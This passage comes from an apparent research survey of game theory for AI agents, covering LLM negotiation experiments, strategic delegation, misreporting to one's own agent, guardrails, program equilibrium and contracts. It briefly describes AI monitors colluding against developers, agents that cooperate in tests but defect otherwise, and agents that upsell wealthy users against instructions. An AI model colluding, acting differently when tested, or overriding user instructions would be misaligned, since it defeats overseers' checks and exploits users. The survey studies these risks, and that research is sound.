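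Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a more realistic bargain, in which a buyer who knows the likely demand for a product negotiates a quantity and a payment with a seller who does not. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba held 9,840 negotiations under the same basic instructions. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Among the Qwen models, the buyer's share ranged from 53 to 91%, depending on the size of the model.

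When the strongest models from different developers faced each other, swapping their buyer and seller roles changed the division of gains by 7 to 18 percentage points. Google's model got 67% of the gains as a buyer and 48% as a seller, whereas the highly capable Qwen model got only 27% as a seller. In Project Deal, the stronger model got better prices, but both models came from the same developer.

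These shares probably do not reflect ideas of fairness. A model that gives 70% to whoever is buying may just negotiate poorly as a seller. The shares also depended on the form of the negotiation. When agents could exchange only numbers, the buyer's share for GPT-5 mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. Instructions affected the shares far more than the choice of developer did. The patience that the prompts assigned to each side accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design could explain.

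Despite these differences, the agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations, whereas two incompatible amTFT agents ended at (0, 0). Language models can respond to disagreement with counteroffers, which amTFT could not do. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium, and lost between 21 and 34% of the possible gains to delay. Pairs of identical models were also slow, so differing norms cannot explain all of the delay.

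*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) provides more direct evidence of fairness reasoning. Its agents, built on Google's Gemini Pro, repeatedly bid for a shared resource or chose how much to produce. When the prompt pointed out the benefits of cooperation, they moved away from the Nash equilibrium towards the highest total payoff, and their written reasoning often referred to fairness. Each agent assumed that its counterpart valued things as it did, and tried to match the counterpart's actions. This worked well when the agents were alike. When they were very different, matching lowered their own payoffs too much and they gave it up. The same difference separates the symmetric and asymmetric versions of Bach or Stravinsky, although here all the agents used one model.

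Negotiators who follow different norms can also get similarly good results. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people and language models in a trading game. People made concessions out of a sense of fairness, while the models negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers, but their total gains could be similar. A principal that checks only the totals would not notice the difference until a counterpart took advantage of its agent.

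*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) suggests that principals who want to coordinate may need to do more than instruct their agents to follow the same principle. In a follow-up with newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 nano were given the same beliefs about how to divide a pot. Models with the "selfless" belief should have kept at most 30% for themselves, but they did not do so consistently, and the pattern varied by model. The size of the differences is uncertain because each condition had only ten games.

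An agreement between principals may also stop working when a developer releases a new model. Affonso found that cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The fall partly reflects the small size of the later OpenAI models, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. The strongest models also played only one game against each fixed opponent. Even so, two principals who had tested their agents together would need to retest them after either one upgraded.

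## Why a principal may give an agent false aims

Two principals can agree on a welfare function and still disagree about its inputs. An agent learns its principal's aims only from what the principal tells it or trains it to pursue. A principal can gain by deploying an agent whose aims differ from its own, because the other agents will adapt to that agent's behavior. Economists call this *strategic delegation*. A surrogate goal also changes an agent's aims, but it is meant to limit the harm from threats.

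### Managers who chase sales

John Vickers described the effect in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), and Fershtman and Judd worked it out for competing firms in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987). In their model, each of two firms has an owner, who cares only about profit, and a manager, who decides how much to produce. The owners first set their managers' rewards, with a weight of α on profit and 1 − α on sales revenue. The managers then learn each other's contracts and compete by choosing quantities at the same time, which economists call *Cournot competition*.

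Suppose the market price is 100 minus the total number of units produced, and each unit costs 40 to make. A manager whose reward depends only on profit takes the full 40 into account. With α = 0.7, the manager counts only 70% of the cost and acts as if a unit cost 28. A manager who treats the unit cost as x and expects the rival to produce q will produce (100 − x − q)/2. If both owners reward profit alone, each firm makes 20 units, the price is 60, and each earns 20 × 20 = 400. These are the profits if each owner chooses between α = 1 and α = 0.7:

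| | Owner 2 rewards profit only | Owner 2 also rewards sales |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 rewards profit only** | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| **Owner 1 also rewards sales** | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If only owner 1 rewards sales, firm 1 makes 28 units and firm 2 cuts back to 16. If both owners do, each firm makes 24 and the price falls to 52. Neither owner could then gain by changing α, so each is left with a profit of 288, although their customers benefit from the lower price.

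Owner 1's gain comes entirely from firm 2's reaction. If firm 2 had kept making 20 units, firm 1 would have earned only 12 × 28 = 336 by making 28.

How an owner distorts the manager's aims depends on how the rival reacts. Suppose the firms set prices instead of quantities, and each sells 43 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, at a unit cost of 10. With honest aims, both charge 21 and earn 242. But in equilibrium both owners penalise sales, so their managers act as if a unit cost 11.50, and both firms charge 22 and earn 252. A manager who is reluctant to cut prices encourages the rival to raise its own. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also found that delegation makes firms compete harder when they set quantities and less hard when they set prices.

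The result has limits even within economics. Fershtman and Judd show that the distortion disappears as the number of firms grows. If owners know demand in advance, they can also order their managers to make 20 units. Nobody can influence a manager who has such an order, so honest production is also an equilibrium, but the manager can't respond to news. Fanti, Gori and Sodini show in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game* that the dilemma can also disappear if managers bargain with owners over their contracts. That is unlikely to help with AI agents, which normally have no say in their reward functions.

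A more serious objection is that the rival may not see the agent's aims clearly. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) shows that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice can eliminate the advantage of moving first. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts, arguing that they would eventually learn them through repeated dealings. This assumption matters less for learning agents, which can adapt to a rival's behaviour without seeing its reward function.

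### Misleading one's own learning agent

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study principals who all use no-regret learners. Each principal, or "user", enters a parameter into its agent, such as a production cost. The agents then play a game repeatedly. If aᵗ is the list of actions in round t, agent i tries to maximise

uᵢ(pᵢ, aᵗ)

where pᵢ is the parameter its user entered. The user's actual payoff is the average of uᵢ(sᵢ, aᵗ) over all rounds, where sᵢ is the true parameter. This creates a game between the users, in which each one's move is what to tell its own agent. The game is *manipulation-free* if telling the truth is a Nash equilibrium, so that no user gains by lying when everyone else is honest.

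A principal can gain by giving a no-regret agent false aims, because the agent does not account for how its own behaviour changes its counterpart's. In Cournot competition, the agents' average behaviour approaches the equilibrium of the game their users declared. A firm that tells its agent that a unit costs 28 instead of 40 therefore gets the same result as an owner who rewards sales. Kolumbus and Nisan use a smaller market, but their payoffs are in the same proportions as those above.

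Their example based on Matching Pennies works differently:

| | Agent 2 plays Left | Agent 2 plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays Top** | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Agent 1 plays Bottom** | −1, 3 | 1, −1 |

User 1 enters the payoff of 2 and user 2 enters the payoff of 3. If both are honest, agent 1 plays Top two thirds of the time and agent 2 plays Left two fifths of the time. User 1 then gets an average payoff of 1/5, and user 2 gets 1/3.

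In this equilibrium, agent 2 has to mix its actions so that agent 1 has no reason to favour Top or Bottom. What user 1 enters therefore determines how agent 2 plays. Suppose user 1 enters 1 instead of 2. Agent 1 then finds the top-left outcome less attractive, so agent 2 can play Left half the time without agent 1 taking advantage of it. Agent 1 still plays Top two thirds of the time, so user 1's real average is

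2 × 1/3 − 1 × 1/3 − 1 × 1/6 + 1 × 1/6 = 1/3

User 1 has gained by understating how much it values the outcome it likes best. User 2 still gets 1/3, but could also gain by lying. In the equilibrium of the users' game, user 1 enters 3, user 2 enters 1/3, and their real payoffs are again 1/5 and 1/3, the same as if both had been honest. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that equilibrium payoffs always equal the honest ones in two-action games of this type, in which the players want opposite things.

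False aims can even help both sides. In the earlier game between a supplier and a customer, the supplier did better by cutting corners whatever the customer did, and each ended up with 1 point. Suppose the supplier also uses a no-regret agent and tells it that cutting corners is worth two points less than it is. The supplier's agent learns to take care, the customer's agent learns to place large orders, and each principal gets 2 points. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a player with a dominant action has a reason to misreport its payoffs whenever it could do better as a Stackelberg leader, provided it can misstate them by enough.

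### Exaggeration under a joint plan

A principal has a more direct incentive to lie when agents maximise joint welfare, because the payoffs it reports help to determine the plan. Shah and Marden's deviating principal exploited this by distorting the payoffs it gave to its own algorithm.

Even the Nash welfare function, which is unaffected by a change of units, offers little protection against other lies. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, Bach gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of 4 and 1, and Stravinsky gives them 2 each. If both report honestly, the function selects a coin toss between the two, with expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Suppose player 2 claims that Bach is worth nothing to it. If the players choose Bach with probability p, the product of their reported payoffs is (2 + 2p) × (2 − 2p), which is highest when p is 0. The players therefore always choose Stravinsky, and player 2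 gets 2 instead of 1.5.

Player 1 can lie in the same way by claiming that Stravinsky is worthless to it. If both lie like this, the plan is a coin toss again, but each then has a reason to exaggerate further. If player 2 claims a payoff of −3 from Bach, the plan selects Bach in only a fifth of the rounds, and player 2 really gets 1.8. But if player 1 also claims a payoff of −5 from Stravinsky, no plan benefits both by their reports, because player 1 appears to gain only if Bach is selected in more than five ninths of the rounds, and player 2 only if it is selected in less than two fifths. The agents then fall back on the disagreement point, and both principals get nothing.

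Competing firms may also face a legal problem if their agents maximise joint profits. Such an agent has much the same incentive as a manager rewarded for a competitor's profits. Fershtman and Judd exclude contracts that reward managers this way, partly because such contracts might be illegal as a means of collusion.

### Rules that make honesty pay

In game theory, *mechanism design* means finding rules under which self-interested players produce a desired result. One approach, best known in the form of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, charges each principal for the harm its report does to others. In Bach or Stravinsky, the plan is Bach because it gives the highest total, 5. Without player 1, the plan would have been Stravinsky, which is better for player 2 by one point, so player 1 pays 1. Player 2 pays nothing, since player 1 alone would also have chosen Bach. If player 2 changed the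 plan by claiming that Stravinsky was worth 4 to it, it would pay 2 for the harm to player 1 and be left with 2 − 2 = 0, instead of the 1 it gets by being honest.

This requires that the principals can express their payoffs in money and that a third party collects the charges. If player 1 paid player 2 instead, player 2 could increase the payment by overstating its loss from Bach. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider such payments impractical in many applications and look for rules that work without them.

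Kleine Buening and colleagues study a policy trained on k people's choices between pairs of options. Under an existing method, one person who misreports can, in the worst case, reduce the average payoff almost to zero. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof rule can guarantee more than 1/k of the highest possible welfare, which is half for two principals. The proof uses the theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. That voter's favourite may be terrible for everybody else, and the two options may both be nearly worthless.

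Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this limit by taking the median of people's estimated preferences for each feature of an outcome. Suppose five people weight a feature at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the last person claims 50, the average rises from 3 to 12, but the median stays at 3. Their method is approximately strategyproof, and its welfare loss shrinks as the number of people and the amount of data grow. But with two principals there is no middle report. The method also assumes that a policy can produce any combination of feature levels, so more of one never requires less of another. That assumption would not hold for principals competing for a scarce resource.

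Even an auction rule designed to encourage honesty may need changing when agents learn. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so people who bid for themselves do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Suppose two learning agents repeatedly bid for an item worth 6 to principal 1 and 8 to principal 2. If both principals tell their agents the true values, agent 2 learns to win. If principal 1 instead tells its agent that the item is worth 10, agent 1 learns to win. Agent 2 then nearly always loses, so it learns little about which bids are best, and its bids can stay well below 8. If they average 5, principal 1 gains 1 per auction.

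*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth et al., 2024) solves this by adding randomness to the auction. For example, an auctioneer could occasionally pick a bidder and a price at random, and sell the item to that bidder at that price if the bid is at least as high. An agent that bid below the value its principal had declared would then sometimes miss a chance to buy the item for less than that value, so even an agent that usually loses would learn to bid the full value. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that under such rules, a principal's gain from misreporting its value to its own agent shrinks towards zero in the long run.

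The proof covers repeated auctions of a single item whose value to each bidder stays the same, with agents that rarely use a bid that has done much worse than another. Randomness also sometimes gives the item to a bidder who values it less. Above all, the remedy needs an auctioneer with the power to set the rules, and companies or states in conflict may have nobody with that power.

### Inferring aims and verifying them

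Agents could instead ignore what principals say and infer their aims from how their agents behave. This makes lying less attractive, since the liar's agent has to act on the false aims all the time. But it does not expose the lie in the Cournot example, because an agent that treats the unit cost as 28 behaves just like the agent of a firm whose unit cost is 28. A rival would need other evidence, such as the firm's accounts.

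A principal could prove its claims by letting an auditor confirm its costs or inspect its agent's reward function. If everyone knows that a principal could prove a favourable claim if it were true, its silence suggests that the claim is false. However, a proven claim can still be vague, as when a firm proves that its cost is below 50 without revealing whether it is 28 or 40. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) identifies conditions under which a sender restricted to verifiable messages does as well as one that could commit in advance to any rule for what to reveal.

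Honesty can also leave a party worse off. If a buyer proves that an item is worth 100 to it, the seller can charge 100. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines cases like this, in which a party that reveals everything gains nothing from the deal. It finds that, in some equilibria, a party able to disclose hard evidence may be worse off than if it had none. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, propose that agents reveal private information only on certain conditions, but this requires the agents to be transparent to one another.

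Developers have reasons to train agents to keep their principals' secrets. *Loyal Agents* (2026) defines an agent's loyalty by how it controls information, because a counterpart can exploit what the agent reveals. The better an agent keeps its principal's secrets, the harder it may be for others to check what that principal wants.

A principal may also have reason to hide things from its own agent. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes personal agents that recommend more expensive options to users they infer to be wealthy, even when asked not to, so a wealthy user would do better to appear poor.

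### A trilemma for guardrails

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, asks when a principal does best to be honest with its own agent. The agent, or *proxy*, takes a report from its principal and turns it into an action. The proxy's *reach* is the set of actions that some report would produce. The most a principal can gain by misreporting is therefore

W = (payoff from the best action within reach) − (payoff from the action an honest report produces)

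Honesty is optimal only if W is zero. A *guardrail* is a constraint on the proxy's output, such as a limit on bids. Let a\* be the best action that was within reach before the guardrail, judged by the principal's true aims. Dube considers three properties:

- The guardrail is *binding* if an honest report now produces something other than a\*.
- It is *truthful* if no other report now does better than an honest one.
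- It is *capability-preserving* if some report still produces a\*.

No guardrail can be capability-preserving and binding and also give the principal no reason to misreport its aims. If it is capability-preserving, some report still leads to a\*. If it is also binding, an honest report leads to an action that is worse for the principal than a\*, so the principal gains by misreporting.

The proof is short because the definitions do most of the work, and it depends on these assumptions:

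- The platform runs the mechanism and the proxies as published, and each proxy responds to reports in a fixed way.
- The other principals report honestly, and the guardrail does not change their proxies.
- There is only one best action within reach.
- The guardrail can remove actions from the proxy's reach but cannot add any.

Under the first assumption, the result describes an agent at one moment, not one that keeps learning from its counterparts. The theorem also concerns only the incentive to misreport, and finding a false report that works may be difficult.

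Suppose a principal values an item at 200, and its proxy bids half the reported value. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, and the only rival is equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 300. A bid of b earns (200 − b) × b/300 on average, which reaches its maximum of 33.3 at b = 100. Now suppose a soft cap reduces the part of any bid above 40 to 40% of its size. An honest report then leads to a bid of 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 64, which earns 29.0 on average. If the principal instead reports a value of 380, the proxy bids 190 and the cap reduces this to 100, which earns 4.3 more than the honest report.

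A hard cap at 40 would remove this temptation, because no report could produce a higher bid, but the principal would earn only 21.3. In this example, a guardrail that moves the honest bid x away from the optimum reduces an honest principal's earnings by x²/300. The principal can recover that loss only if some other report still produces a better bid.

Dube tested 25 commercial language models from five providers as proxies under the soft cap. The principal gained by misreporting with every model, and 17 models made identical bids, which gave an average W of 5.79. Dube imposed the cap without telling the models about it, so the results mostly confirm the arithmetic and don't measure how real safety training affects honesty.

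Letting the proxy choose within its constraint worked better in most cases. When five models could choose from a menu of allowed bids, four chose the best one after an honest report, so misreporting no longer helped. The fifth, GPT-4o, bid too high. When the models instead had to calculate their bids from the cap's formula, only two did well, and the other three overcorrected. Dube suggests that a safety filter on a language model's finished output may encourage users to disguise what they want, while a model that looks for the best permitted answer gives them less reason to.

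An agreement to maximise joint welfare can face the same problem. If the agreement keeps an agent from the action that serves its principal best, but the principal can still get that action by entering different preferences, the principal has a reason to enter them.

A guardrail that looks harmless when each principal is considered alone can also prevent them from cooperating. Dube's example is a Stag Hunt in which two agents get 4 each if both hunt stag, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and hunting hare always pays 3. Suppose both proxies hunt hare when their principals report honestly. Hare is then each principal's best reply to an honest counterpart, and a guardrail that replaces stag with hare still allows it. But the guardrail removes the equilibrium in which both hunt stag, so the highest total payoff the principals can reach in equilibrium falls from 8 to 6.

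## Agents that can read or bind one another

Principals can give their agents false aims because nobody else can see inside them. Software can be more open than people, since its owner can show a counterpart the exact rule it will follow. If agents can read each other's code before acting, or bind themselves to an agreement, their principals can get cooperation even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent playing tit-for-tat has no later round in which to retaliate.

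### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz defined *program equilibrium* in 2004. Each principal submits a program that receives the other program's source code as its input and then picks an action. Let U₁(π₁, π₂) be principal 1's payoff when it submits program π₁ and principal 2 submits π₂. In the notation of Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, the pair (π₁\*, π₂\*) is a program equilibrium if

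U₁(π₁′, π₂\*) ≤ U₁(π₁\*, π₂\*) for every program π₁′

and the same holds for principal 2. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing agents, as a learning equilibrium is. The difference is that a principal can no longer switch agents in secret, because the other agent reads the new code before it acts.

The simplest program of this kind cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. With the standard payoffs, two CliqueBots get −1 each. If one principal submits a different program, the other's CliqueBot defects and the first principal gets −2 at best, so neither gains by switching.

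This cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. If two companies both wanted to cooperate but wrote their own versions, their programs would defect against each other. A learning agent such as Composer would stop matching its partner after one update. Principals could give their programs a list of acceptable partners, but they would have to extend it for every new version.

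A program could instead simulate its counterpart to predict its action. But if the counterpart does the same, each simulation contains another, and neither program ever reaches a decision.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues avoid this regress with FairBot, a program that cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its counterpart will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Its proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs.

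Two FairBots might seem to be stuck, each waiting for the other. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. It states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The argument runs as follows:

1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second one does.
2. If A is provable, the second FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
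3. Therefore, if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

A real program cannot search forever, so it must limit the length of the proofs it considers. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that two copies of the program still cooperate if the limit is large enough.

If FairBot's axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A principal that submits a different program against FairBot therefore gets −1 if the program cooperates and FairBot can prove that it does, and −2 or −3 otherwise. Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with some that use different axioms.

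Barasz and colleagues fault FairBot for cooperating even with a program that always cooperates, which gets it −1 when it could have had 0. Their remedy, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that its counterpart will cooperate with it and that its counterpart would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot meets the second condition, but only because it can find no proof that a program that always defects will cooperate. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is free of contradictions, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself. PrudentBot therefore uses a stronger set of axioms for the second proof.

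This difficulty is harder to avoid when searches have a limit. Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof that a search has failed may be longer than the search. One of their programs cooperates with every program except one that it looks for by name. It cooperates with FairBot only because its own search fails, and whether FairBot can prove within its limit that the program will cooperate depends on an open question about the lengths of proofs. If FairBot can't prove it, FairBot defects against a program that cooperates with it.

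Programs meant to achieve cooperation can also fail because they respond differently to a lack of proof. Suppose FairBot meets a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its counterpart will defect, and both have the same search limit. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so Duclaux and colleagues deduce that the two must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. It gets 0, and the other program gets −3. Duclaux and colleagues checked this result and the rest of their theory by computer.

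### Language models that read strategies

Few agents are simple enough for proofs of this kind. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code. Analysing that code was so hard that the top three programs ignored it and played at random.

Language models are much better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled.

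An equilibrium can survive errors at this rate. Suppose an agent cooperates if it judges that its counterpart will, and misjudges 16% of counterparts. Against this reader, a constant defector gets 0.16 × 0 + 0.84 × (−2) = −1.68 on average. Two such readers whose errors are independent average −1.16 each, so a principal facing a reader still does better with a reader than with a defector. However, nobody wrote the 239 strategies to deceive a reader, and a rival principal might write code that does.

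Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents, all using the model Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, an agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new Python program of its own. This program could read the opponent's current code before playing ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game. Some agents were told only to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

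The other agents exploited the honest ones only moderately. In a simulation where successful types spread, the purely self-interested type took over in the Coin Game, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma the population could settle on either the honest or the deceptive type. These results are weaker evidence about transparency than they seem, because the programs read their opponents' code mostly in the first stage. After that, they relied on earlier play, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they moved towards simple versions of tit-for-tat. Each stage had ten rounds, so repetition alone could explain much of the cooperation.

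Glass removed the repetition and replaced code with plain English. One player reads a written description of the other player's strategy, then either shares a sum of money equally or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both descriptions and applied the first player's strategy. In a tournament of nine strategies, the winner shared only with those that would share with it. Eight of the nine strategies, including its own copy, shared with it. The purely selfish strategy came last because only the unconditionally generous one shared with it. The generous strategy came second to last.

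Players who could read each other's strategies still disagreed about norms. One player refused to share with anyone who was generous to selfish players, and another refused to share with anyone who would take from a generous player. They understood each other correctly, but each still took everything from the other. The tournament also assumed that every player follows its published strategy, since the model carried out the strategies for them.

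### Partial transparency and collusion

Even without a counterpart's code, an agent will often know something about it, such as which company made it. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that language models may cooperate more when given a signal of how similar they are to their counterpart. In one version of the experiment, both agents saw a percentage based on a comparison of their answers to a standard test.

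Duclaux and colleagues studied how much information about each other programs need in order to cooperate. They used eight programs, including a FairBot with a search limit. Each program received a signal that partly reduced its uncertainty about which of the eight it was facing. The program cooperated if the probability that it was facing one it would cooperate with met a threshold.

With a threshold of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a threshold of 0.5, removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough, and some types of signal needed to remove less. A threshold of 1 required complete transparency. These figures depend on the library and on an assumption about the open question on proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency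 still led to full cooperation, but cooperation did not begin at a single point.

Cooperation between agents can harm other people. Developers may use one AI system to check another and report misconduct. If each system has an incentive to report the other, but both do better if neither reports than if both do, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation means collusion against the developer. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat transparency between agents as something developers may want to limit. Customers could similarly be harmed by pricing agents that read each other's code to keep prices high.

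### Contracts and mediators

Agents that cannot read each other can still make a binding agreement if a third party enforces it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes unconditional commitments from those that depend on what others do. A promise to cooperate only if the other player does is enough to solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, but an unconditional promise is not, because the other player still gains by defecting.

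A *contract* can instead change the payoffs. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 1.5. A lone defector then gets 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, and the cooperator gets −3 + 1.5 = −1.5. Each player now does better by cooperating, whether the other cooperates (−1 rather than −1.5) or defects (−1.5 rather than −2). A *mediator* is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. It can cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. This gives each player the same incentives as CliqueBot does, without either having to read the other's code.

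Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared these arrangements with ordinary repetition and with reputation systems that show each player's past behaviour to new partners. Six models from four developers played four social dilemmas in every combination. For contracts and mediators, each agent proposed its own design, and the agents voted on which to use. On a scale where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates, the average payoffs were:

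| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation | 23–32% |
| Repetition | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

In theory, all these arrangements can sustain full cooperation, though repetition and reputation require players to expect to play long enough, and reputation also requires them to see enough of their partners' history. But unconditional defection by everybody is also an equilibrium under each arrangement, so the models still had to settle on cooperation. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that shifted towards the most successful models, payoffs rose to at least 99% with repetition, mediators and contracts.

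Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% of the payoff from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%, partly because it was sometimes too generous to defectors. An enforceable contract can prevent conflict and still leave a principal with a low payoff if its agent negotiates poorly.

Agents can also learn when to bind themselves. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu and Subramanian (2025) trained agents that propose plans and choose whether to commit to them. These agents earned more reward than agents trained with the comparison methods.

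### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces CT-Bench, a test that gives agents something more complicated to agree on. Two players cross a four-by-four board, and entering a red or blue square uses up a chip of that colour. Each player starts with two green chips for the start and goal squares, but one player's other chips are all red and the other's are all blue. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over. A player can promise to use its own chips for some of its partner's moves, and can break that promise later.

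The researchers used 80 boards. On 20 of them, both players could reach the goal alone, and on another 20, neither could. The other 40 were asymmetric: the red player could reach the goal alone, but the blue player needed help. Before the game, the players could negotiate one of three kinds of contract:

- **A coded trading contract** lists the squares that each player will pay for. The game makes the payments automatically, and a player that cannot pay scores 0.
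- **A natural-language trading contract** covers the same kind of deal, but leaves it in the players' own words. A language model reads the negotiation and decides whether each move is covered.
- **A points contract** transfers some of a player's points to its partner when the player reaches the goal.

The six models tested were GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen models. Without contracts, the players failed to make 32% of the payments they had promised, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The figure ranged from 1% for Haiku to 94% for the smaller Qwen model. Coded trading contracts raised the average joint reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

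Results also depended on whether the contract was written in code or natural language. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded one and 46% with a natural-language one. The two kinds of trading contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to finish. Players with natural-language contracts then proposed fewer than half as many additional deals, often explaining that their contract already covered what they needed.

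Asymmetric boards are closer to a bargaining problem. A red player that takes the shortest route alone uses 6 of its 16 chips and scores 20 + 5 × 10 = 70. It loses 5 points if it covers one of the blue player's moves, so it gains only if the blue player covers at least two of the red player's moves in return. The red player would then score 75, and the blue player, which cannot finish alone, would score 65. Without a contract, no model found a deal on any asymmetric board that beat both players' solo scores.

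Coded trading contracts raised the blue player's average reward on these boards by 68% but made no significant difference to the red player's. In about half of the contracts, each player paid for the same number of squares, although the red player could have asked for more. Points contracts were much less equal. On 39% of asymmetric boards, only one player was to receive anything under the contract. Red players that made take-it-or-leave-it offers did particularly well, securing an average of 7.4 points more than they gave.

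Each model played only against a copy of itself, usually once per board. CT-Bench therefore does not show whether separately designed agents would agree on such contracts, or how much a principal would gain by deploying a tougher negotiator. CoopEval mixed models, but in much simpler games.

### Can a principal disclose a neural network?

Program equilibrium assumes that an agent runs the code it shows and that its counterpart can understand that code. Both conditions are hard to meet with neural networks. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that a network's weights are millions of numbers that another agent cannot interpret. Even for ordinary code, no general method can determine how every program will behave. Lin and colleagues instead have language models write policies as readable code, which other models interpret.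 A principal that does this can disclose its agent's policy, but the agent must do without any abilities that such code cannot express.

Cryptography can help check whether an agent runs what its principal says it runs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a way to prove, without revealing a network's weights, that it computed an output correctly. Such proofs can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) cut this from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a random sample of the computation.

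This would be enough for a version of CliqueBot. Two principals could agree on a network, and each agent could refuse to cooperate unless its counterpart proved that it was running that network. Such a proof would not be enough for FairBot, because knowing which network produced an answer does not reveal what the network will do next. If the agents learn, the principals would also need to verify the training rule and the data, or repeat the check after each update. An agent that learns in context can change its behaviour even if its weights stay the same and pass every check.

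Testing a counterpart's behaviour is a weaker substitute, because tests deter defection only if the agent cannot tell them from real encounters. If it can, its principal can have it cooperate in tests and defect otherwise. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that transparency does not change which outcomes are stable if each principal could always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently.

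Disclosing an agent's weights or learning rule also lets a rival train another agent to exploit it, as Weis and colleagues did with their frozen model. Wyse and colleagues note that an agent's negotiations can also reveal what its principal wants, which the other side can exploit. Proofs that keep the weights secret reduce the first risk but don't prevent negotiations from revealing what the principal wants.

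### Commitment races

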